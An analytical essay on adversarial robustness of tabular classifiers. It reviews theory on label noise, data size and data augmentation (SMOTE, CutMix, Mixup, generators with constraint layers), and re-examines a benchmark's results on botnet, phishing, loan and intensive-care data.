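Several theoretical papers from 2020 don't show whether more data makes a standard model easier to attack, although their titles suggest they do. They measure performance on clean data, mostly after adversarial training.

In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) compare the clean loss of an adversarially trained model with that of a standard one. They assume two classes with bell-curve features, a linear model with bounded weights, and a loss equal to $-y$ times the model's score, where $y$ is the class label. The attacker can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. As training rows are added, the gap in clean loss first widens and then closes if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the signal $\mu$ (the mean of $y$ times the feature), but always widens if $\varepsilon$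 is larger. They find the same pattern for features with two values, although their attacker changes these by fractions, which a real yes-or-no column doesn't allow.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, use the same set-up but follow the clean loss of the adversarially trained model on its own. They report three patterns:

- Against a weak attacker, every additional row reduces the loss.
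- When the attack is slightly smaller than the signal, the loss falls, rises and then falls again.
- When the attack is larger than the signal, the loss eventually rises with every additional row.

The formula behind both sets of results seems to contain a mistake. The papers give the adversarially trained weight as $W\,\mathrm{sign}(u - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u))$, where $u$ is the average of $y$ times the feature in the training data and $W$ is the largest weight allowed. When $0 < |u| < \varepsilon$, this formula gives the feature full weight in the wrong direction. But the loss under attack at weight $w$ is $-uw + \varepsilon|w|$. With $W = 1$, $u = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the loss is 1.3 at $w = -1$ and 0 at $w = 0$, so the model should ignore the feature.

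With the corrected weight, Chen and colleagues' pattern still appears, although the gap against a strong attacker levels off at half the value they give. For a single weak feature from the earlier example and an attack of 0.15, the gap widens until about 38 rows and then closes. Min and colleagues' middle pattern does not appear in this model, because each added row lowers the loss whenever the attack is smaller than the signal, but the loss still rises against a strong attacker.

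Min and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the formula. In simulations with ordinary classification error and one feature, they again saw the error rise and then fall when the attack was slightly smaller than the signal. They also prove a result for a grid of points where the two classes lie opposite each other across a line. If the attack is larger than the distance between the classes, protecting a training point means moving the boundary past the opposite point, which the model then misclassifies. Every new location in the training data adds another such error. An attack that large can turn a row into a typical member of the other class, so the attack budget is unreasonable.

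Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues study the reverse effect in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), where rows added for robustness increase the error on clean data. They treat adversarial training as augmentation, but their theorem covers any added rows with correct targets, so it also applies to standard training on augmented data. They assume linear regression without noise and a learner that picks the smallest weights that fit every row exactly.

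Adding a correct row to the training data can increase a model's error. Suppose the true target is $A + C$ and a third column, $B$, has no effect. The only training row has $C = 1$ and zeros elsewhere, so the smallest weights that fit it are 0 for $A$, 0 for $B$ and 1 for $C$. If we add a row with $A = B = 1$, $C = 0$ and the correct target of 1, the smallest weights that fit both rows are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which divide the weight equally between $A$ and $B$. If the squares of $A$ and $B$ average 1 and 10 in new data, and the columns are uncorrelated, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. If both squares average 1, the error instead falls from 1 to 0.5.

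The new weight on $B$ is also fragile. If an attacker can easily change $B$, they can now use it to shift the prediction, even though $B$ has nothing to do with the target. Adding a correctly labelled row has made the model less accurate and easier to manipulate.

More data can't make a model rely on fragile features once the training rows determine every weight. A linear model for the loan data would avoid this problem because it has a few dozen weights and more than 900,000 training rows. Neural networks are more susceptible because they have many more weights than columns.

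For neural networks on CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small training sets, especially of handwritten digits, and reduced it on large ones. Both results could fit a gap that opens and later closes as data is added, as in Chen and colleagues' model of a weak attacker, but the experiments used different attacks and networks.

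### Must accuracy and robustness conflict at all?

They need not when the classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For two classes $\mathcal{X}^+$ and $\mathcal{X}^-$, take the sign of

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^+)}{2r}$$

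This classifier assigns an input to whichever class is closer. A change smaller than $r$ can't bring an example closer to the other class than to its own, so the classifier makes no errors with or without such an attack.

Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in the pixel value where they differ most, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. The classes in the other three datasets are also more than twice the attack size apart, except for a few duplicated or badly labelled images. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example are not separated in this way, because their bell curves overlap and the attack moves each weak feature by the full distance between the class means.

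The result shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but standard training may not find it. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a network with standard training classified 93.81% of clean images correctly, but none after the attack. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that, even when the data is separated, the number of rows needed to learn a robust linear classifier can grow in proportion to the number of features while the number needed for an accurate one doesn't.

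How well the classes separate probably varies a lot between tabular problems. The loan networks have an AUC of about 0.71, which suggests that many borrowers who repay look almost the same in the data as borrowers who default. Some conflict between accuracy and robustness may be unavoidable on the loan data. The classes in the botnet data look much closer to separated, with AUCs around 0.99.

Limits on what an attacker can change in a table can also help. If two rows differ in a column the attacker can't change, the attacker can't turn one into the other, however close they are in the remaining columns. The relevant distance is therefore the length of the shortest path of allowed changes. Anyone with a labelled table can estimate it by finding, for each row of the attacked class, the nearest row of the other class that has the same values in all the fixed columns.

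### What synthetic rows could change

A generator fitted to the table adds no outside information, but its synthetic rows can change how useful the existing columns appear.

CutMix can make a model rely on fragile features. It builds each new row from two rows with the same label, so each column predicts the label as well as before. But two columns in a new row come from the same original row only about half the time, which halves the correlation between them within a class. Columns that partly repeat each other then look more independent than they are, and a model will give them too much weight.

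The effect can be large. Suppose that in the earlier example, with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, every pair of weak features has a correlation of 0.1 within each class. The best model for the real rows has 96% accuracy on them, which falls to 72% when the attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.6. The best model for CutMix rows gives the weak features almost twice as much weight, and its accuracy on real rows falls from 94% to 47% under the same attack. A model trained on equal numbers of real and CutMix rows would fall between the two.

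This could be one reason CutMix so often lowered robust recall with standard training, but it is a conjecture, and a change in the decision threshold already explains some of those losses. The original hypothesis, that a model becomes more accurate by using fragile features, fits fewer of the benchmark's results because augmentation seldom raised AUC. The best candidate for an example is RLN trained with TableGAN rows on botnet traffic, where a threshold shift can't explain the loss of robustness.

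Robust recall alone can't show which explanation is right, because it measures whether an attack succeeds, not which columns the network relies on. A more direct test would shuffle the columns that an attacker can easily change, first among test rows of the same class and then across all test rows, and measure how much AUC falls for the same network trained with and without synthetic rows. The second shuffle is needed because shuffling within a class preserves those columns' own signal about the class. If augmentation makes a network depend more on these columns, shuffling them across all rows should lower AUC more for the network trained with synthetic rows than for the one trained without them.

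## Can wrong labels, impossible rows or interpolation create weak spots?

A synthetic row can have the wrong label, describe a patient who could not exist, or fall among rows of the other class because it was interpolated between two real rows. The theoretical case that such rows make a model easier to attack is strongest for wrong labels, but results on tabular data give more support for interpolation. There is little evidence so far that impossible rows have this effect.

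### How one wrong label can expose many rows

Suppose a generator produces a typical phishing URL and labels it "legitimate". A network flexible enough to fit that row will predict "legitimate" in a small region around it. Few real phishing URLs fall in the region, so test accuracy hardly changes, but an attacker can search for that region.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved how bad this can get. They assume that every row has a true class, that each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$ independently of the others, and that the model fits all of the labels, including the wrong ones. The adversarial risk is the probability that a random row has a point within distance $\rho$ to which the model assigns the wrong class. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover all rows that can occur. If the number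 of training rows $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then the adversarial risk is at least 1/4, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds for any kind of model and any training method.

A slightly simplified version of the argument goes like this:

1. Two rows in the same ball are at most $\rho$ apart, so an attacker can turn either into the other.
2. One of the two classes makes up at least half of all rows. Ignore every ball in which that class accounts for less than $1/(4N)$ of all rows. The ignored balls hold less than a quarter of all rows between them, so the other balls still contain at least a quarter of all rows from that class.
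3. A training row falls in a given one of these balls, belongs to that class and has a wrong label with probability at least $\eta/(4N)$. With enough training rows, every one of the balls will almost certainly contain such a row.
4. The model fits the wrong label, so every row of that class in the ball has a misclassified point within reach.

With $N = 100$ and $\eta = \delta = 0.05$, the theorem requires 16,000 × log 4,000, or about 133,000 rows. Each ball that counts then contains about 330 training rows of the class on average, about 17 of them mislabeled. The theorem's constants are larger than necessary, since the simplified argument requires only about 61,000 rows.

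The vulnerable quarter may consist entirely of rows that nobody wants to attack, such as ordinary network traffic. The only label errors that affect robust recall are botnet connections labelled "ordinary". Ordinary connections labelled "botnet" cause false alarms but give a botnet operator no weak spot.

The same argument applies to the attacked class alone. Ignoring domain constraints, if 100 balls cover that class and 5% of its training labels are wrong, about 30,000 training rows from the class are enough to limit robust recall to one half. The real botnet training data contain about a thousand botnet connections, but augmenting the data a hundredfold adds about 100,000 more if the generator preserves the share of botnet connections. Augmentation could therefore supply both the wrong labels and enough rows for the theorem to apply.

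### Why the theorem may not apply to real tables

The number of balls needed can grow exponentially with the number of columns. If columns run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, covering every combination takes 1,000 balls for three columns and $10^{28}$ for 28. Real rows fill only a small part of that space, but yes-or-no columns keep the number high. Under the benchmark's standard budget, no ball can contain two rows that differ in such a column, so each combination of yes-or-no values that occurs in the data needs at least one separate ball.

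Paleka and Sanyal show that no general theorem can avoid this problem. They construct data on a high-dimensional sphere where random points lie so far apart that a model can fit every wrong label and still be robust, even when the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Real networks, though, can become vulnerable with far less data than the theorem requires. For handwritten digits, the required number of images is hundreds of digits long, but in earlier experiments with 50,000 images, label noise already made networks much easier to attack.

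One possible reason is that networks don't confine a wrong label to the smallest possible region. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line and a model whose regions are T-shaped. The stem of the T touches the line only at the mislabelled point, but an attacker who can move points off the line can push many correctly labelled ones into the wide bar above it. Domain constraints may reduce this risk in tables, because a row that leaves the usual pattern often violates one of them.

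The theorem also has a version for part of the data. Suppose $N$ balls cover a region that contains a share $\mu$ of all rows. The theorem then requires $1/\mu$ times as many training rows for the same $N$, and the adversarial risk is at least $\mu/4$. For example, if ten balls cover a dense region with 20% of the rows, about 48,000 training rows with 5% wrong labels guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 5%. Network traffic is probably closer to this case than photographs are, because many connections are nearly identical.

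Another condition is that the model fits every label. Image networks can come very close. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) replaced 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained a standard network for 200 passes over the data. The network's final error on the corrupted labels was 0.28%.

The networks that Simonetto and colleagues trained had far fewer chances to memorise wrong synthetic labels. There were a hundred synthetic rows for every real one, but each batch held equal numbers of both, so each synthetic row appeared about once for every hundred appearances of a real row. A network is therefore much less likely to memorise an isolated wrong label, though it could still learn one that the generator repeats across a whole region.

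Generators also don't make errors uniformly at random, and the distribution of errors matters a lot for robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 with human-annotated labels, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on clean labels, while uniformly random errors at the same rate did more harm. The human errors were concentrated on unusual images, so they left fewer typical images vulnerable to attack.

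A tabular generator probably makes most of its label errors where the classes overlap. Rows there are already close to the decision boundary and easy to attack, so a wrong label does less damage than it would in the middle of a class. No one has measured the label errors of the benchmark's generators. Label errors are hard even to define for loans, because borrowers with nearly identical data often have different outcomes.

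### How often generators produce impossible rows

Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic data generators often produce impossible rows. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, they tested five generators on six datasets and wrote between 4 and 31 rules for each dataset, such as "the highest haemoglobin level is at least as high as the lowest". In more than half of the 30 combinations of generator and dataset, most synthetic rows broke at least one rule. On the intensive-care data, over 95% of the rows from four of the five generators broke a rule, and on the loan data, every row from WGAN did.

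These rates may overstate the problem. If a dataset has 31 rules and a generator breaks each one independently in 10% of rows, 96% of its rows break at least one. A row also counts as impossible if its highest haemoglobin level is below its lowest, whether by a trivial amount or by half.

The rates also vary between experiments. *Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports 47.5% rather than 100% for WGAN on loans, and 70.4% rather than 13.1% for GOGGLE. Its experiments used a different set of rules, so the rates are not fixed properties of the generators.

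### How a constraint layer repairs a row

Stoian and colleagues end the generator with a constraint layer that changes each impossible row into a nearby possible one. Their example has two rules, $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_2 > 5$. The layer processes the columns in an order the user chooses, here $x_1$ then $x_2$.

Before it can repair anything, the layer has to work out what the rules imply for $x_1$ alone. Since $x_1$ is at least $x_2$ and $x_2$ is above 5, $x_1$ must be above 5 too. Without this hidden rule, the layer might accept $x_1 = 3$ and then find no valid value for $x_2$. For each column in turn, it finds the lower bound $lb_i$ and upper bound $ub_i$ that follow from the rules and the columns already processed, and then computes

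$$x_i' = \min\big(\max(x_i, lb_i),\, ub_i\big)$$

A value inside the bounds stays the same, and a value outside moves to the nearest bound. To get strictly above 5, the example uses 5.1:

| Generated row | $x_1$ after repair | $x_2$ after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (7, 3) | 7 | 5.1 |
| (3, 3) | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The layer is differentiable, so the generator can train with it in place. With the layer, no synthetic row broke a rule. Models trained only on the synthetic rows also did somewhat better on real data. Their average F1 score rose from 0.344 to 0.409 with GOGGLE's rows and from 0.463 to 0.483 with WGAN's, and stayed about the same with CTGAN's. When Stoian and colleagues applied the layer only after training the generator, the scores hardly changed.

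This layer handles only linear inequalities, which always define a convex set. In a convex set, every point on the line between two valid rows is also valid. Many real rules don't define convex sets. In a table of house prices, Stoian and Giunchiglia use the rule that a house with a zip code from 98006 to 98008 costs more than $225,000. Houses at $150,000 in 98003 and 98009 both satisfy this rule, but the point halfway between them is a $150,000 house in 98006, which violates it. SMOTE can therefore produce an impossible row from two valid ones, even if it uses a single random fraction for the whole row.

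Their newer layer accepts rules that combine inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". For each column, it finds one or more allowed intervals and moves any invalid value to the nearest endpoint. If the zip code comes first in the order, the layer raises the price of the house in 98006 to just above $225,000. If the price comes first, it changes the zip code instead.

The difference matters for the benchmark's data because half of its 14 phishing rules are if-then rules, such as the one about "http" and slashes. In Stoian and Giunchiglia's tests, the older layer left more than half of the rows impossible in five of 25 combinations of generator and dataset. The newer layer left no impossible rows and improved the F1 score over the unrepaired generator in 19 of 20 classification comparisons.

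Discarding the impossible rows lowered F1 in 17 of the same 20 comparisons. In one dataset, only 16.9% of TVAE's rows were impossible, but discarding them cut the average AUC of the trained models from 0.858 to 0.522, which is close to random guessing. The impossible rows may have included most of the rare class.

### Does repair improve robustness?

No one seems to have shown that training on impossible rows creates weak spots. Both papers on constraint layers measure how useful the synthetic rows are as a replacement for real ones, and the 2024 paper also measures how easily a classifier can tell the two apart. Neither paper attacks a trained model or adds the synthetic rows to real data.

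Training on impossible rows could, in principle, make a network more or less robust. An attack that produces an impossible row fails, so a weak spot among such rows doesn't directly help an attacker. But the network's predictions for those rows can affect its predictions for nearby possible rows.

Repair can also introduce new problems. The CutMix borrower from the first section has 14 open accounts but has held only 10 in total. Depending on the order of the columns, repair lowers the open accounts to 10 or raises the total to 14. Either way, the borrower has now never closed an account, which is possible but doesn't resemble either parent. The row keeps the label "default", and nothing checks whether it still fits.

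Repair also leaves many rows that only just satisfy the rules, for example with the highest haemoglobin level exactly equal to the lowest. If one class needs more repair than the other, a network could learn to treat equal values as a sign of that class.

A rough comparison is possible because Simonetto and colleagues used the same five generators and three of the same datasets. If impossible rows weakened models, the generators that produced the most of them should have lowered robust recall the most. The table sets the 2024 rates of impossible rows beside the benchmark's robust recall with standard training:

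| Generator | Impossible rows, phishing | TabTransformer | RLN | Impossible rows, intensive care | TabTransformer | RLN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.089 | 0.108 | | 0.459 | 0.609 |
| WGAN | 11.1% | 0.200 | 0.214 | 98.2% | 0.376 | 0.574 |
| GOGGLE | 5.9% | 0.049 | 0.039 | 78.2% | 0.383 | 0.525 |
| TableGAN | 4.9% | 0.020 | 0.039 | 96.4% | 0.376 | 0.589 |
| CTGAN | 3.1% | 0.253 | 0.219 | 99.9% | 0.441 | 0.472 |
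| TVAE | 3.0% | 0.168 | 0.081 | 99.9% | 0.493 | 0.621 |

Contrary to expectation, more impossible rows did not mean less robust networks. On the phishing data, WGAN's rows broke the rules most often, but training with them about doubled the robust recall of both networks. On the intensive-care data, nearly every TVAE row broke a rule, yet TVAE was the only generator that made both networks more robust. GOGGLE produced the fewest impossible rows on that data and made both networks less robust.

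The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from STG on the loan data, where WGAN augmentation lowered robust recall from 0.536 to 0.377. The shift in the decision threshold explains a fall only to about 0.48. But on the same data, CTGAN fell even further below the recall expected from its own threshold shift, even though only 11.8% of the rows it generated were impossible.

This comparison assumes that the benchmark's synthetic rows were similar to those in the 2024 paper, which is uncertain. Simonetto and colleagues published synthetic data generated both with and without the constraints, but don't specify which version they used for training. One of their results suggests that they used rows repaired to satisfy the constraints, since their detector could not distinguish WGAN's loan rows from TableGAN's. If all of WGAN's rows had broken a rule and only 6% of TableGAN's had, as in the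 2024 tests, checking the rules alone would have separated them almost perfectly. So either the rows had been repaired or the detector missed a large difference. If they had been repaired, the table doesn't show the effect of impossible rows.

### When a mixed row lands in the wrong class

SMOTE usually creates a new row by interpolating between a real row and one of its five nearest neighbours in the same class, so most new rows stay close to real ones. This can fail when a cluster is very small. In an isolated cluster of three botnet connections, each connection has only two neighbours nearby, so its other three must be botnet connections from outside the cluster. Interpolating towards one of those can place a new row among ordinary traffic with the label "botnet".

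This error does little harm to robust recall. SMOTE normally adds rows only to the rare class, so if that is the attacked class, a misplaced row makes the model flag a larger region. An attacker must then change a row more to avoid being flagged, but the model also raises more false alarms.

On large tables, SMOTE has little effect on the shape of the boundary. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, prove that as the number of original rows grows, SMOTE with its default settings tends to copy them, because their nearest neighbours get closer. They also prove that it produces hardly any rows near the edge of the class, because a row there has neighbours mostly on its inner side and the new rows fall further in. Attacks succeed at the edge, so SMOTE adds few examples where they would be most useful and mainly gives the class more weight.

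Researchers have designed many variants of SMOTE to place interpolated rows more carefully. Intharah and colleagues found that none of the variants they tested beat plain SMOTE in AUC when used with strong models. So misplaced rows probably do little harm to a strong model's clean performance, but these tests did not include attacks.

CutMix can produce more damaging errors. For example, two borrowers might both have repaid their loans, one earning 200 thousand and borrowing 100 thousand, the other earning 30 thousand and borrowing 10 thousand. SMOTE's midpoint would be a borrower who earned 115 thousand and borrowed 55 thousand, which is reasonable. CutMix can combine the second borrower's income with the first one's loan, creating a borrower who earns 30 thousand, borrows 100 thousand and carries the label "repaid".

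No rule forbids such a loan, so a constraint layer would not change the row. But the row has the label an attacker wants, in a region where most real borrowers would default. This problem arises whenever the class depends on a combination of columns, such as loan size relative to income.

### Why Mixup might protect against weak attacks

Mixup, in contrast, blends rows of different classes along with their labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues argue that this makes a network's output change roughly linearly between training examples. Suppose a legitimate URL sits at 0 on some scale and a phishing URL at 1. A standard network can fit both with a boundary at 0.9, so an attacker only has to move the phishing URL by a little over 0.1. With Mixup, the point at 0.7 is labelled "70% phishing", so a boundary at 0.9 no longer fits the training data, and training pushes the boundary towards 0.5.

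Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They write a mixed row as the original row $x_i$ plus a step towards a random other row $r$:

$$\tilde{x} = x_i + (1-\lambda)(r - x_i)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the original row in the mix. Expanding the loss around $x_i$ to second order gives the ordinary loss plus penalties on the slope and curvature of the model's output. An attack exploits steep slopes, so a penalty on slope should help. For logistic regression, with weights $\theta$ and $d$ columns, they prove that

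$$\tilde{L}^{\text{mix}}(\theta) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{l}_{\text{adv}}\big(\varepsilon_i\sqrt{d},\,(x_i,y_i)\big), \qquad \varepsilon_i = |\cos(\theta, x_i)|\; c_x\; \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$$

The left side is the approximate Mixup loss. The right side is the average approximate loss under an L2 attack of size $\varepsilon_i\sqrt{d}$, where every row has length at least $c_x\sqrt{d}$. A low Mixup loss therefore guarantees a low approximate loss under a small enough attack. The same result holds for ReLU networks if the slope of the output at $x_i$ replaces $\theta$.

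The largest attack a row is protected against varies by row. If $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the expectation in the formula is 1/3, because the formula gives more weight to mixes close to the original row. For rows of length 2, the protected distance is then two thirds of the cosine. In an experiment on 100 artificial points, the smallest cosine after training was 0.06 and several were above 0.8, which gives protected distances from 0.04 to over 0.53. The benchmark's attack budget of 0.5 would exceed the protected distance of many rows, though the benchmark's rows have different lengths.

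The theorem assumes the model classifies every training row correctly, which is unrealistic for the loan data. It also relies on a second-order approximation, which is accurate only for small changes. Zhang, Deng and colleagues say their analysis explains robustness to small attacks, which tend to take a single step along the gradient, and they leave multi-step attacks as an open question. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used attacks with at least ten steps when they found that Mixup made image networks easier to fool, so their result doesn't contradict the theorem.

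Mixup also makes wrong labels harder to memorise. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 20% random labels, the predictions of a network trained with strong Mixup differed from 86% of the corrupted labels after training, and its test error was 6.4%, compared with 16.6% without Mixup. This removes a condition of the theorem on wrong labels. But Mixup can introduce its own label noise, which a network starts to fit late in training, according to work reviewed in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024).

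Some of that noise comes from mixed rows that belong to a different class from their label. Suppose two patients who died had body temperatures of 33 and 41 degrees. Averaging them gives a healthy 37 with the label "died". *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) describes a dataset on which a model can nearly minimise the Mixup loss and still fail to fit the original training data. It concludes that Mixup's gains in accuracy and robustness need not hold on every dataset. Wrong labels of this kind are a real concern for tables, which have many columns where both extremes are dangerous.

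None of this theory applies to a network trained with the benchmark's version of CutMix, which combines only rows of the same class. The combined rows carry no information about how the output should change between classes. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also tried mixing only examples with the same label and did not get Mixup's gains.

### Which explanation fits the results on tables?

Errors from mixing rows fit the results best. If such errors create weak spots, CutMix should do more harm than generators that learn how the columns depend on each other, and CutMix lowered robust recall more often than any other augmentation. There are exceptions, such as RLN on botnet traffic, where CutMix raised robust recall from 0.940 to 0.953. The pattern also doesn't prove that misplaced rows were the cause, because CutMix weakens the correlations between columns too, which can make a network rely more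 on fragile ones, and in some networks it mainly moved the decision threshold.

Memorised label errors are unlikely to explain most of the benchmark's losses, given how rarely each synthetic row appeared in training and how TableGAN compared with CTGAN. TableGAN includes a classifier that learns how labels relate to the other columns, which should make its labels more accurate than those of a generator without one and so reduce any harm from wrong labels. Yet TableGAN lowered robust recall in most networks, while CTGAN, which has no such classifier, raised it more often than it lowered it. The comparison is weak evidence, because the classifier may not work well and a lower threshold accounts for some of CTGAN's gains.

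Two changes to CutMix would help distinguish the remaining explanations. The first is to swap related columns together, such as income and loan size, which should prevent many of the misplaced rows and preserve those correlations. The second is to keep the original CutMix rows but remove any whose label is very unlikely according to a strong model trained on real data. The lost correlations are the more likely cause if only the first change restores robustness, while the misplaced rows are the more likely cause if the second is enough.

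## Why does adversarial training change the picture?

Adversarial training also teaches the model to withstand attacks on the extra rows, so each row can improve its robustness. In standard training, extra rows affect robustness only incidentally. Image classifiers become more robust when their adversarial training includes many good synthetic images. In the benchmark's tests on tables, synthetic rows made some adversarially trained networks much harder to attack and others much easier.

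### Adversarial training without synthetic rows

The table shows how robust recall changed when Simonetto and colleagues replaced standard with adversarial training, using real rows only:

| | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet traffic | 0.953 → 0.953 | 0.940 → 0.971 | 0.408 → 0.940 | 0.953 → 0.951 | 0.000 → 0.002 |
| Loans | 0.079 → 0.703 | 0.000 → 0.630 | 0.024 → 0.104 | 0.536 → 0.121 | 0.004 → 0.000 |
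| Phishing | 0.089 → 0.567 | 0.108 → 0.562 | 0.495 → 0.698 | 0.580 → 0.900 | 0.110 → 0.918 |
| Intensive care | 0.459 → 0.651 | 0.609 → 0.666 | 0.503 → 0.521 | 0.638 → 0.452 | 0.053 → 0.584 |

Adversarial training improved robustness in only 15 of these 20 networks, although Simonetto and colleagues write that it did so in all cases. It made STG less robust on three datasets, most of all on loans, where clean recall also fell from 0.664 to 0.156. Clean AUC fell in 19 of the 20 networks, though by less than 0.01 in 13 of them.

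Adversarial training mostly failed with TabNet. Of the 20 TabNets trained adversarially on data other than phishing URLs, with and without synthetic rows, 19 have an MCC below 0.05, and the other one catches 1.5% of botnet traffic.

### A correlation that is mostly arithmetic

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that clean and robust performance are correlated after adversarial training. If so, a team could choose its augmentation by clean results alone. But the correlation is between clean and robust recall, and it depends heavily on a few failed networks:

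| Dataset | Standard training | Adversarial training | Without nearly failed networks | With AUC instead of clean recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Phishing | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| Intensive care | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The first two columns are as published and apparently already leave out networks with an MCC of exactly 0. The last two are derived from the detailed results. On phishing URLs, dropping one TabNet that catches under 1% of phishing lowers the correlation from 0.70 to 0.47. On loans, the change comes from dropping two networks with a recall below 0.16. On botnet traffic, dropping two TabNets that catch almost no botnet traffic lowers the published correlation from 1 to 0.54.

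Even the 0.95 for intensive care is less impressive than it looks. Robust recall equals clean recall minus whatever the attack takes away. If that loss is unrelated to clean recall, the correlation between clean and robust recall is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{recall}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{recall}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{loss}}^2}}$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation across networks. For the intensive-care networks, these are 0.083 for recall and 0.029 for the loss, so the formula gives 0.94. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for the loss, it would give only 0.38. The high correlation therefore mainly reflects the fact that the attack now takes a similar amount from every network. That is a real success for adversarial training, but it doesn't mean that a model which is better on clean data is also harder to attack.

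Shifting the decision threshold also moves clean and robust recall together, but it doesn't change AUC. Robust recall correlates weakly with AUC on all three datasets. Excluding the failed TabNet lowers the correlation on phishing URLs to −0.59, because STG and the other TabNets have low AUCs but the highest robust recall.

### Does augmentation help adversarially trained networks?

In adversarially trained networks, adding synthetic rows helps robustness about as often as it hurts. Excluding TabNet and five other collapsed networks, the benchmark has 87 networks that combine adversarial training with synthetic rows. Robust recall was higher in 46 of them than in the same design adversarially trained on real rows only, lower in 37 and unchanged in 4.

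Simonetto and colleagues present a more favourable count. For each of 20 combinations of design and dataset, they compare the best of six augmented versions with the single version without augmentation, and the augmented one wins in 16. But the best of six would usually win even if augmentation did nothing. By chance alone, the version without augmentation would come first about once in seven, or in roughly 3 of the 20 combinations, compared with the 4 in which it actually did.

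They also report that CutMix was the best augmentation in 7 of the 20 combinations. Their detailed results don't support this if "best" means the highest robust recall, because CutMix never had it. Excluding TabNet, CutMix lowered robust recall in 10 of 16 networks, so the benchmark's recommendation of CutMix for robustness looks doubtful even with adversarial training.

Individual networks show large effects in both directions. The last column gives the robust recall that a change in the decision threshold alone would produce, by the same bell-curve estimate as before:

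| Network, data and augmentation | AUC | Recall | Robust recall | Expected from the threshold alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer, phishing, CTGAN | 0.974 → 0.963 | 0.939 → 0.930 | 0.567 → 0.660 | 0.54 |
| VIME, loans, TVAE | 0.713 → 0.705 | 0.655 → 0.678 | 0.104 → 0.661 | 0.12 |
| TabNet, phishing, CTGAN | 0.947 → 0.943 | 0.995 → 0.901 | 0.918 → 0.899 | 0.54 |
| RLN, loans, CTGAN | 0.716 → 0.704 | 0.695 → 0.737 | 0.630 → 0.543 | 0.68 |
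| RLN, loans, GOGGLE | 0.716 → 0.710 | 0.695 → 0.678 | 0.630 → 0.320 | 0.61 |
| STG, phishing, TVAE | 0.949 → 0.961 | 0.943 → 0.957 | 0.900 → 0.795 | 0.92 |

Of these six networks, VIME improved the most. Adversarial training on real loans alone barely made it more robust, but with any of the six augmentations its robust recall was at least 0.529. RLN used the same synthetic rows but became less robust with five of the six augmentations, so the quality of those rows can't be the whole explanation.

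TabNet trained with CTGAN's synthetic rows seems slightly less robust than TabNet trained without them, but it is probably the better defence. Without the synthetic rows, TabNet flags 59% of legitimate URLs, and flagging so many URLs makes a high robust recall easy to reach. With them, it flags 20% of legitimate URLs, and the attack overturns almost none of its correct flags.

STG with TVAE is the benchmark's clearest case of augmentation that improves clean performance but lowers robustness. Its recall, MCC and AUC all improved (MCC rose from 0.734 to 0.786), which happened in no network with standard training, but its robust recall fell by more than 0.1. Part of that drop comes from a somewhat stricter threshold, since the model flags 18% of legitimate URLs rather than 22%. At equal false positive rates, its robust recall would be about 0.83, still below the 0.900 it had without augmentation.

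The other five augmentations also raised STG's AUC on phishing URLs and lowered its robust recall. Adversarial training on real rows had lowered this network's clean AUC unusually far, from 0.973 to 0.949. The synthetic rows in effect undid part of that training, with TVAE reversing half of the AUC loss and a third of the gain in robustness.

### Stronger attacks

Simonetto and colleagues also varied the attack budget. They tried perturbations of 0.25, 1 and 5 instead of 0.5, gradient attacks of 5, 20 and 100 steps instead of 10, and genetic searches of 50, 200 and 1,000 generations instead of 100. For each design, they compared the most robust network that used both augmentation and adversarial training with the one that used adversarial training alone.

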